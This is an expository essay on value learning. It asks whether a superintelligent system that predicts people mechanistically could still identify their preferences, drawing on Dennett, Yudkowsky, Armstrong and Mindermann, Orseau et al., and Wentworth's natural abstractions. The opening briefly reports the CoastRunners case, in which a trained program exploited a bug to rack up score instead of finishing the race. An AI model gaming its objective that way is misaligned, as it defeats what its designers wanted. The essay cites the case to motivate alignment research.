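# How a superintelligent system that models humans mechanistically could still locate human preferences

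## What is the difference between predicting people and knowing what they want?

Value learning is the project of having an AI system infer what people want and use the result as its objective. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values, and it exists because objectives written by hand tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention the game CoastRunners, in which a trained program never finished the course. It had found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles. The score it maximised wasn't what anyone wanted, and learning the objective from people looks like a way to avoid that problem.

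Work on value learning usually describes people roughly as they describe one another, as agents who have desires and more or less act on them. A sufficiently capable system might instead predict people best the way an engineer predicts a pump's behavior, from the parts and the forces on them, without using a concept like "want". Such a system would know what everyone was going to do, but this leaves open whether it would also know, or could find out, what anyone wanted.

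### Ana as a mechanism and as an agent

Suppose Ana buys cigarettes whenever she passes the shop near her flat, throws them away at home, and says she wants to quit.

Ana can be described as a mechanism. On her way home, light from the shop's sign reaches her retinas. Nerve cells altered by years of nicotine respond, other cells respond to those, and some seconds later her legs turn, her arm lifts and a card touches a reader. In her kitchen, the sign is out of view, a different pattern of activity dominates, and her hand opens over the bin. When a colleague asks her a question, the sound moves her eardrums, and after a long series of events her tongue and larynx produce the sounds "I want to quit". The word "want" appears in what she says but not in the explanation of why her mouth made those sounds.

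We can also describe Ana as an agent. She wants to stop smoking, but she also craves cigarettes. The craving is strongest when she is in front of a shelf of them, so she buys a pack at the shop. At home the craving fades, and she gets rid of the pack because she believes she will end up smoking it if she keeps it. She tells people she wants to quit because it's true.

The mechanical and agent accounts both predict that tomorrow the person will buy a pack on the way home, throw it in the bin while it is still full, and give the same answer to the same question. But the mechanical account needs the state of billions of cells to do this, while the agent account fits into a short paragraph.

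The philosopher Daniel Dennett named these two ways of predicting. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduces them with a chess-playing computer. Someone taking the physical stance predicts a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The computer's opponent could in principle do this by tracing the electrical energy through the machine until it printed its move, which Dennett called a "pointless and herculean labor". Someone taking the intentional stance predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The opponent would work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains how to use the intentional stance. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to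 desire, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those desires given those beliefs. If the thing turns out to be less than rational, the predictor assumes less rationality.

The design stance lies between the two and predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for readers interested in AI, describes a housekeeping robot from all three stances. The robot's working parts are literal gears in one description, a processor and memory in another, and beliefs and goals in the last. In Dennett's view, anyone can move between stances without inconsistency. The chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance and its repairman takes the physical one, and neither is mistaken about what the computer is.

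A mechanistic model of a person predicts her behavior from physical or computational parts, without using any description of what she wants. It doesn't have to model individual atoms. A simulation of Ana's neurons would qualify, and so would a huge learned program whose internal quantities have no names in any human language.

Someone who wants to help Ana needs to know whether to fetch her a pack or suggest a different street. How much computation the prediction takes hardly matters for this. On the agent account, the helper should suggest the different street. The mechanical account, as it stands, gives no answer, because it describes both the purchase and the trip to the bin as things her body does and doesn't identify either as the lapse.

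Another account fits Ana's behavior as well as the agent account above. She would behave identically if she enjoyed buying cigarettes, enjoyed throwing them away even more, and said she wanted to quit because people like to hear it. Dennett concedes that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, the intentional stance yields no clear and stable answer about what they believe and desire. He holds that in such cases there is no fact about exactly which desires the person has, whereas a stricter realist would say that the fact exists and the method misses it. If Dennett is right and Ana is such a case, a system that searches for what she really wants may fail because there is nothing quite so definite to find. Dennett did think that radically different but equally good interpretations of a person were a worry for metaphysics and negligible in practice. The second account of Ana does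 sound far-fetched, but a machine would still need some reason to treat it that way.

### Yudkowsky's remark

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that a powerful mind could do without describing humans as agents. The essay is mainly about how to measure a mind's power to steer the world towards outcomes it prefers. This requires knowing what the mind prefers, and Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that. If thirty coin flips produce a jumbled string, for example, how does an observer know that no mind wanted exactly that string?

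His answer is that a statement of what a mind wants and how capable it is must shorten the description of later events by more than the statement's own length. Otherwise, the statement doesn't help predict those events. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads".

Ana passes this test, at least for her neighbours. They use some of what they have seen of her to infer that she wants to quit smoking but gives in at the shop, and this helps them predict what she will do in a new situation. If the shop closes for a month, they expect her to go without cigarettes rather than cross town for a pack.

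Yudkowsky adds that the intentional stance applies only if no better description makes talk of goals unnecessary. A sufficiently powerful mind might have such a description of humans, because it could model the regularities of their brains "like moving parts in a machine". Ana's neighbours need to refer to her desires to predict what she will do because they cannot follow her neurons. A mind that could follow them would be like Dennett's imaginary Martians, who predict the day's trading on Wall Street from its particles.

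This is one sentence in a numbered list. Yudkowsky hedges it with a "might" and does not argue for it at length, so it is weak evidence about what real systems will do. He also notes twice that his criterion is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what an observer needs in order to predict. It implies only that prediction alone would give the powerful mind no reason to describe Ana as having desires. She could still have them, and the mind could still be able to describe her that way. A system built for value learning may have a reason to do so because its job is different.

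Yudkowsky's test compares the lengths of descriptions. An exact measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Suppose someone logs what Ana does each time she passes the shop, and the log is "buys" repeated three hundred times. A one-line program can print it, so its complexity is low. If she had tossed a coin at the door each day instead, the shortest program for the log would almost certainly be about as long as a plain record of the tosses. The measure depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that changing the language shifts the values by at most a constant, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large if the language is perverse enough. The measure is attractive for value learning because it puts Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, into mathematical form. One might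 then hope that the simplest explanation of Ana's behaviour also gets her wishes right.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. The learner could imitate the routes or look for the reward function that best explains why the expert drove that way.

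Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reward function is often more useful than imitation when the system must outperform the human, work in new surroundings or be interpretable. For example, a household assistant that only copied Ana would buy a pack on every errand and drop it in the bin.

A policy specifies what a person does in every situation, including those that never come up. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses policies that give probabilities, so Ana might buy nine times out of ten. Armstrong and Mindermann use a simpler kind, with one action per situation. The table shows Ana's policy in three situations and adds a reward function, which formally represents her preferences and is based on the guess that she wants to be rid of tobacco.

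| Situation | What Ana does | Reward for that | Reward for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the shop | Buys a pack | −1 | +1 (walks past) |
| At home with a pack | Throws it away | +1 | −1 (keeps it) |
| Asked about smoking | Says she wants to quit | +1 | −1 (says she is happy as she is) |

A perfectly rational person with these rewards would walk past the shop. Ana doesn't, so something must stand between what she wants and what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call it the planner: a map from a reward function to a policy, which carries all of a person's rationality and bias. Ana's planner, on this guess, picks the action with the higher number at home and in conversation, and the one with the lower number wherever cigarettes are on sale. Write $R$ for the reward function, $p$ for the planner and $\pi$ for the policy. Then

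$$p(R) = \pi,$$

and any pair $(p, R)$ that satisfies the equation is a decomposition of the policy.

Other pairs of planner and reward function also fit Ana's behaviour. In one, she loves buying and binning, so her reward function gives +1 for everything she actually does, and her planner is flawless. Some ambiguity arises even for people who make no mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the IRL problem ill-posed because many reward functions can produce the same observed behaviour. The ambiguity is far worse when the planner is also unknown, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the policy alone never singles out one pair.

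Their set-up also shows the gap between prediction and preference in its simplest form. They assume the observer knows the person's policy and her surroundings perfectly, so it can predict her every act and would learn nothing more by watching her. It still has to do its actual task, which is to find a good decomposition of that policy.

### Containing, locating and acting on preferences

The claim that a superintelligent system would "know what we want" can mean three things, and people can easily argue for one and then conclude another.

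A model contains Ana's preferences if it includes all the facts on which they depend. This is a weak condition. If what she wants depends only on physical facts about her and the world around her, a complete physical model must contain it, just as a scan of a novel in an unknown language must contain the plot. When we ask whether people's preferences are somewhere inside a system that predicts everything they do, we are first asking whether the system contains them in this sense.

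To locate Ana's preferences, the system has to distinguish the patterns that are what she wants from the habits that get in the way. This step is most of the difficulty. If a system that knows the mechanism still described people as agents, it would at least have a list of candidate desires to start from. Complete knowledge of behaviour might determine which candidates are her actual preferences, or knowledge of the brain might, since a mechanistic model covers what happens in Ana's head between the sign and the purchase, and a bare policy does not. If neither is enough, the system might rely on explicit principles for interpreting people, or on the judgements that people already make about one another.

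A system can locate Ana's preferences without making them its objective and acting on them. A tobacco company that perfectly understood her wish to quit could use that knowledge to decide where to hang the sign. A system might also serve Ana tolerably well without ever identifying what she wants, for example by doing what she asks and leaving her free to change her mind. But it is doubtful that it could do this while ignoring her agency, because asking and changing one's mind are things that agents do.

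## Would a system that knows the mechanism still describe people as agents?

Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful enough mind might have no use for describing Ana as an agent. Whether he is right depends on how the agent description and the mechanical one compare on the same behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a test that compares them.

### Scoring agents against devices

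A device description specifies how a system's inputs determine its outputs. An agent description names what the system is trying to achieve and derives the outputs from that. Many systems can be described either way. A thermostat can be described as starting the heating whenever the temperature is below the setting, or as trying to keep the room near the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. An agent description suits a falling stone less well, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. It better suits the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network picks a move straight from the position without searching ahead. A device description of it consists mostly of a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while the agent description "it wants to win at go" takes six words.

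Suppose an observer has recorded the inputs $x$ that a system received and the outputs $y$ that it produced. The observer also has a large collection of possible devices. Each device $d$ assigns a probability to the recorded outputs, and the observer gives it a prior weight $w_d$, with all the weights adding up to one. The weighted average is the device mixture:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x).$$

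The observer builds the agent mixture $M_g$ in the same way out of goals. For each goal, it works out the best actions and assumes that an agent takes one of them except when it makes a mistake. Nobody knows how often the agent makes mistakes, so the observer averages over every error rate from never to always. Each mixture then gets a prior probability of one half, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

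The halves cancel. The result depends only on which mixture gave the higher probability to what the system actually did.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. Their devices react only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move. This makes 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, or about $10^{14}$ possible tables of reactions. The device mixture initially favours no table, so when the triangle first meets a context, all four moves have probability 1/4. If it turns left, the probability of turning left in that context rises to 2/5, and after a second left turn there, to 1/2.

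Each score below is a negative log likelihood, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the whole path. Lower is better, and a score one point lower means the mixture gave the path about 2.7 times the probability.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
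| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes course for another | 64.49 | 92.14 with one fixed goal, 30.30 if goals can switch | Depends on the agent mixture |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

On the straight path, the agent description leads by 6.85 points, which makes it about 940 times as probable as the device description. On the circular path, the device description is more than 200 million times as probable, because a few reactions explain the circling and seeking a balloon does not. The agent description can still win when the path is inefficient. It leads by a wide margin for the triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, because simple reactions would have been very unlikely to get it there.

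The path with a change of course is the closest to Ana's case. If the agent mixture assumes a single goal throughout, the device description is strongly favoured. If it allows goals to switch, with a small probability penalty for each switch, the agent description is favoured by an even wider margin. Orseau and colleagues add that the switches have to be rare, but Ana switches every evening, always in the same two places. After a year, "buys at the shop, bins at home" is a two-line device description that fits perfectly. Her neighbours' account, that she wants to quit and gives in at the shop, does better only when something new happens, such as the shop closing for a month.

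### Adding the true mechanism

The devices in the gridworld are crude reflexes. A superintelligent system could put something much better in the device mixture, and an illustrative calculation shows how much difference that makes. The calculation is not from Orseau and colleagues, but it uses their scores for the straight path to the magenta balloon.

Suppose one more device joins the mixture. It is an exact model of whatever moves the triangle, and it predicts every step to the balloon with certainty. Call its prior weight $w$. It gives the path a probability of 1, so the device mixture as a whole now gives the path a probability of at least $w$. The agent mixture gives it $e^{-11.31}$. The device description therefore wins once

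$$w > e^{-11.31} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about 1.2 in 100,000. If every extra bit of description halves a device's weight, the exact model can be roughly 16 bits long and still win. Two typed letters take up that much space in a computer's memory.

No model of a brain fits into 16 bits. But the allowance grows as the observer watches, because the agent description keeps leaving some doubt about what comes next and the exact model leaves none. Suppose the neighbours' account leaves one bit of doubt about each of Ana's choices, as much as there is about a coin toss. If she makes a choice every second for sixteen hours a day, and an exact model of her takes a billion bits, the model would need a billion choices, or about 48 years, to make up for its length. A real model of her brain would be far longer, since one bit per nerve cell already comes to tens of billions.

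So a system that had to write out Ana's brain just to predict her might do better with the neighbours' account for her whole life. But Orseau and colleagues mention that an observer's prior could depend on its background knowledge and computational limits. If a system had already scanned Ana's brain for some other reason, such a prior would give the exact model of her most of the weight from the start, and the agent description would fall behind almost at once.

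### What computation costs

So far only the length of a description has counted, and running time has been free. Orseau and colleagues also consider a device mixture of this kind that contains every possible computer program. Under the Solomonoff prior, a program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, however long it takes to run. One part of such a program can be an interpreter for agents, which takes any goal as input, works out the best actions and outputs them. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, then every agent in the agent mixture has a double among the devices that behaves identically and is only $c$ bits longer. It follows that

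$$M_d(y \mid x) \geq 2^{-c} M_g(y \mid x).$$

However long the observer watches, the device description is never more than $c$ bits longer than the agent description. If the interpreter took 10,000 bits, or about half a page of text, then describing something as a device instead of an agent would add at most half a page.

A system that stopped describing people as agents would give up very little besides the word "agent". The programs that predict people as well as the agent mixture does work by running a planner on a goal, so they contain both the planner and the goal.

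Running the interpreter takes time, though, because planning means comparing many possible futures. A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer, which makes the bound much weaker. It can also favour the agent mixture too much, because the observer works out the best actions separately and doesn't count that time against the agent. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest giving a goal of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$, which would reduce the weight of a 20-bit goal from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. Nothing in the triangle's behaviour supports that penalty over a milder one. The observer has to decide beforehand how to account for computation, and in close cases that decision will determine whether the triangle is described as an agent.

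Predicting a system's behaviour from its mechanism can take an enormous amount of computation. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer who used the rule to predict its next move would have to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. An observer who knew that it was playing chess could just look for a good move, and would usually be right. Dennett grants that predictions from the physical stance are more accurate, but says the computation they require is "usually unbearable".

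A superintelligent system could do more of that computation than anyone now can, but its resources would still be finite. It might have eight billion people to predict, and any computation it avoided for one person could be used for another. This is a good reason to expect it to use some high-level description of people, but a weaker reason to expect that description to mention beliefs and desires. The philosopher Paul Churchland, whom Dennett discusses, thinks neuroscience will find a pattern so much better than everyday psychology that people will stop using everyday psychology for most purposes. Dennett thinks this is possible but offers to bet against it, mainly because nobody would want a description hardly shorter than a list of what every neuron is doing. A machine might find a compact description in terms that no human has thought of, unless the natural abstractions hypothesis is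 true and different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts.

### The Martians' case

Dennett's Martians have no such limits. In *True Believers*, Dennett uses them to answer an objection that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick.

On Dennett's theory, having beliefs and desires means being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. This seems to include far too much. We can predict what a lectern will do by treating it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance doesn't help us predict anything about it that we couldn't already predict. But Martians who could calculate from the particles, days in advance, which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average wouldn't need the stance to predict stockbrokers either.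 By the same test, it seems that stockbrokers would have no beliefs relative to the Martians, and that whether a person has beliefs depends on who is predicting their behaviour.

Dennett replies with the example of a broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

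He then imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She repeats that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among many other things, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling knows nothing about the junction, and his success looks like magic to the Martian.

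Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who enters a contest is already treating its opponent as someone with beliefs who wants to win. He uses this flaw to support his argument, saying that beings that observe, theorise, predict and communicate view themselves as intentional systems. The Martians might therefore fail to recognise humans as agents, but they must have the concept of an agent.

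The first two steps prove less than they seem to. The Martians could repeat their calculation with different finger movements and find that the closing average came out the same. They would then know about the pattern without any notion of what ordering shares is. The Earthling's success in the contest doesn't depend on desires in particular either. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl will come to rest at the bottom. A person can see this at a glance, but a Martian who could only trace trajectories forward would find the person's prediction just as magical, even though the marble has no desires. In both cases, the Martian lacks a coarser pattern than the particles provide.

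A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that if the Martian's calculations covered the Earthling's body as well, the Earthling's prediction wouldn't surprise the Martian. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that a piece of mechanism so cut off from the relevant events had produced a true sentence about them. That may be so, but this gap in its understanding wouldn't stop the Martian from predicting anything.

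The claim about how the Martians must see themselves is also too strong, since a weather model predicts without viewing itself as anything. Dennett is more convincing when he says that anyone who intends to learn what others know has to take the intentional stance towards them. This would apply to an AI system that relied on people's testimony, but whether such a system could serve people without taking that stance is a separate question.

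### Patterns that an observer can ignore

*Real Patterns* contains a better answer to the charge that beliefs are relative to the observer. Dennett considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Transmitting it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form a row of bars with a few strays, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with it. So if "she wants to quit but gives in at the shop" shortens the record of what Ana does, it shortens it for everyone, including the Martians, however good they are at physics. By contrast, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* treats the fit between the stance and a system as objective only from the point of view of a given observer.

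However, this definition also seems to make the lectern's desire a real pattern, because "It wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than a list of the lectern's position at every second. Dennett excluded the lectern by comparing the intentional stance with the best available alternative. The new definition avoids relying on an observer by comparing the stance with the worst alternative instead, but this also removes Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern.

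Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a condition that would rule out attributing wants and thoughts to a lectern. Such attributions are legitimate only when they group together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that one trigger covers every case, and saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal finds food in many different ways and in response to many different cues. In each episode, the animal could get food and did something likely to get it, and this is what unites them. Bennett accepts that chemistry could explain each episode separately, and more deeply.

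Ana would meet this condition if she threw packs away, asked a colleague to smoke elsewhere and sometimes took the long way home. Those actions involve different muscles and different cues, but her wish to quit connects them. Whether she meets the condition doesn't depend on what the observer could have predicted anyway, so she meets it even if the observer is a Martian. But the Martian can predict each action from its own causes without losing accuracy if it never notices the connection, and Yudkowsky's suggestion requires nothing more. Bennett finds it incredible that a physiological account would show such unity on its own. If he is wrong, and one circuit in Ana's brain drives all three actions, then a mechanistic model would contain something quite like a desire under another name.

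An observer who looks for intentional patterns may also find more than one. In 1981 Dennett thought rival interpretations of a person were negligible in practice. In 1991 he described two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently but predict her behavior about equally well. They can disagree even about whether she will take her own life. Each makes some wrong predictions and attributes them to noise, and Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact that settles which of them has identified her real beliefs.

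### Can anything fail to be an agent?

The comparison between agents and devices assumes that the two are different things. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour can separate them even in principle. They use coinduction, a branch of mathematics suited to processes that unfold step by step without end. They define a system as something that produces an output, takes an input and thereby becomes a new system with its own next output. To interpret a system as an agent is to imagine an environment for it in which success may or may not occur at each step. The system counts as behaving rationally if no other behaviour would give it a better chance of succeeding at least once. The imagined environment represents what the system believes as well as what it wants, so it doesn't have to be the real one.

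McGregor and colleagues prove that for any system whose behaviour involves no chance, there is an environment in which that behaviour is the only optimal one. In the environment they construct, success has a probability of 3/4 at every step as long as the system keeps to its actual behaviour. After a single deviation, success can never occur again. A system that never deviates is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while one that deviates at the first step has a 1/4 chance of never succeeding, and any later deviation also leaves some chance of failure. On this interpretation, Ana believes that she will lose any further chance of success unless she buys the pack at the shop and throws it away at home, and the lectern believes the same about standing still.

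*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), a less technical companion to the proofs, adds that every system, even one that acts at random, has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind. It describes the result about deterministic systems as a sort of "no-go theorem" and cites *Agents and Devices* as an approach that has to overcome it.

The theorem does limited damage to that approach, because it excludes only tests that make no assumptions about which goals are plausible. The gridworld test gave sensible results because its agents could want only one of four balloons. If "make exactly these moves" were also a possible goal, the circling triangle would be a perfect agent. But stating that goal takes about as many bits as stating the device's table of reactions, so under a prior that favours short descriptions, it gives the agent description little advantage.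 Orseau and colleagues had already written that every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device, and had asked only how much sense each description makes to a given observer.

McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework does not determine which interpretations are better or more natural. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of how to decide well with limited memory or computation. In one of their examples, a driver with no memory needs to take the second of several identical motorway exits. The driver's best policy is to toss a fair coin at every exit to decide whether to take it, which succeeds one time in four. An observer who knew about the missing memory could recognise this as the best the driver can do, whereas one who didn't might see only random turns. So both the observer's computational limits and those of the observed system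 matter, and a mechanistic model of Ana would contain a good deal of information about hers.

Suppose a superintelligent system compares the two descriptions of Ana, with an exact model of her brain among the devices, and classes her as a device. That wouldn't show that she has no wish to quit. In the balloon illustration, adding one device to the observer's list reversed the result for a path that the triangle had already taken. The triangle hadn't changed, so the reversal can't have been a discovery about whether it had a goal. The test also classed the circling triangle as a device, even though the experimenters could steer it through any moves they liked and whoever made it circle presumably wanted it to.

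## If a system can predict everything people do, are their preferences somewhere inside it?

If a system classes Ana as a device, its model of her might still contain her wish to quit. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, considers this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay on whether AI systems might end up with human values through ordinary training. He starts with an idealised predictor that simulates every molecule in a group of people.

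### What the molecules leave open

Wentworth argues that this simulation contains all the information about human values, in exactly the way people do. Values have some physical basis in people, and a model that predicts the world well enough has to predict those parts of people too, however it is written. So the simulation contains Ana's preferences, in the weak sense that it includes all the facts they depend on.

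The simulation lacks an embedding of values, a mapping from a person's values to the corresponding parts or patterns of the model. Without one, an engineer couldn't tell a system to act on Ana's wish, because he couldn't specify which pattern of molecules he meant. Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone doesn't define human values, and that the hard part is pointing to them.

The engineer can find out whether Ana will reach for a pack of cigarettes tomorrow by running the simulation forward and seeing where her arm ends up. To find out whether she wants to quit, he needs a rule that takes in the positions and velocities of some $10^{27}$ atoms and returns a yes or a no. Countless rules return "yes" and countless others return "no", and the simulation is equally accurate whichever he picks. He could even write a rule that finds a wish to become an opera singer, just as he could write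 a codebook that turns any long string of digits into any message he chose, in which case the message would come from the codebook. Saying that her preferences are "in there somewhere" therefore means very little until someone restricts which rules are allowed.

Wentworth's argument also covers only models that predict the world in general, including what goes on inside people. A system that had to predict only Ana's purchases could use the rule "buys at the shop, bins at home", which doesn't include what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete table of what she would do in every situation doesn't single out what she wants.

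### Trees and what matters far away

Wentworth points out that the same is true of trees. A molecular simulation of a forest contains everything about its trees, but it has no label marking which molecules make up a tree. Researchers have found something like that label in many neural networks that learned by prediction. In these networks, the concept "tree" has a simple embedding, such as one neuron or one direction in activation space (a particular weighted combination of a few neurons' activity). Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a simple embedding, since the molecular simulation lacks one. But networks with different designs and training data have one, so whatever produces it can't depend heavily on a particular design or dataset.

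His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. By "abstraction" he means a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away. Someone across a valley can see a tree's height and rough shape, but could never detect the effect of its molecules' exact positions, because the unobserved motion of the air in between masks it. An abstraction is natural if it summarises everything relevant to anything far away and stays much the same however one defines "far away". Such summaries help a network with limited capacity because they let it predict distant things without tracking every detail.

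In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth gives the full hypothesis, which is that many kinds of mind that learn or evolve in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions. These are mostly the ones humans use, and they mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance. Distance here means the number of intermediate causes, not necessarily physical distance. According to Wentworth's telephone theorem, the only information relevant over a very long chain of local interactions is information that the chain conserves almost perfectly. This information can be a tiny summary of the original system. For example, a water bottle has something like $10^{23}$ particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation.

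Wentworth also argues from how babies learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, a learner that considered every possible way of sorting one-megabyte images would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples, so the baby must start with a short list of candidate concepts. This is good evidence that humans share abstractions with one another, but weaker evidence that machines share them too, because the baby has the same type of brain as the person teaching the word.

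Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that something can be a natural abstraction even if its origins were haphazard. Evolution put human values together from whatever helped people's ancestors reproduce, but it put trees together in the same way, and "tree" is still a good summary. In his view "human" is the natural abstraction, and humans have values in roughly the sense that trees have branching patterns. The information in the abstraction splits approximately into components, and values are one of them.

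A branching pattern is visible from across the valley, but unless somebody scans her brain, Ana's wish affects distant things only through what she says and does. On the rival account, she enjoys buying and binning cigarettes and has no wish to quit. The shop's sales, the contents of her bin and her colleague's opinion of her are the same on either account. A summary of what matters far away would therefore also be the same, and it would describe what Ana tends to do without settling which account is true. To get from that summary to her wish, Wentworth needs the information to split into components in the right way, and the comparison with branching patterns gives little reason to think it does.

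### When two observers must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a more precise version of part of this idea in *Natural Latents*. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions but may explain them with completely different concepts. The paper gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her concept translates into Bob's.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two things that both observers can see, such as Ana's behaviour in January and her behaviour in June. Each observer has a latent variable $\Lambda$, a quantity that it infers instead of observing directly. A latent variable mediates between the two months if, once its value is known, neither month gives any further information about the other:

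$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

It is redundant if either month alone reveals its value, so that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in any part of the container gives the temperature of the whole, and once the temperature is known, observing the molecules at one end gives no further information about those at the other.

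Suppose Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate. By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it can be recovered from either January or June alone, so it is information the two months share. Bob's variable contains all the information they share, because it mediates, so it determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use the whole of January as his variable, or the whole of June. Alice's variable can be a function of both only if it can be recovered from each month alone.

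The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flipping it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain. The theorem guarantees that an observer who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

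Bob could be a system that models molecules. His latent variable could be the complete physical state of Ana and her surroundings on 1 February, which would mediate between January and June because the past affects the future only through the present. If Ana's wish to quit is a natural latent variable over those two months, then the physical state Bob models determines whether she has it. This partly supports the claim that his model contains the wish, but it doesn't give anyone the function that identifies the wish from that state. Wentworth and Lorell say that observers would still have to do the hard work of learning which words refer to which latent variables.

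The redundancy condition also limits what the theorem can cover, because each set of observations must reveal the natural latent variable on its own. The two accounts of Ana predict the same January and the same June, so neither month can reveal which account is correct, and the difference between them can't be a natural latent variable over her behaviour. The difference might be a natural latent variable over two sets of brain recordings, if each set showed it. The guarantee doesn't help with anything the observations leave undecided, and natural latent variables don't always exist.

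### Predictors that need no summaries

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth concedes that a low-level physics model doesn't need abstractions, because it already passes huge amounts of information around at every step. He says no real system will have that much capacity for the foreseeable future. But Dennett's Martians do have that capacity, so the argument from limited capacity gives no reason to expect their model to contain a simple embedding of values.

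Wentworth has since given an argument that would apply to much more powerful systems. *The Plan* (2025), an update on his research with Lorell, describes gas molecules bouncing around in a box. Every collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, and even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty about a real gas. Before long, the only facts that help any observer predict the gas are its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. An earlier edition, *The Plan* (2023), quotes Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, who uses the same example to distinguish sharply between what a superintelligence can predict and what an omniscient being can. On this view, a superintelligence faces the same kind of limit as we do, and Wentworth's concession covers only the omniscient being.

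This is convincing for gases, but people retain far more information than a gas does. The connections between Ana's neurons can store a memory for decades, and a small difference in them may change what she says next year. A system that had scanned her brain might predict her best by tracking a vast number of connection strengths. That would still be a summary, since it leaves out the positions of water molecules, but the gas example doesn't imply that any of these quantities would be her wish to quit.

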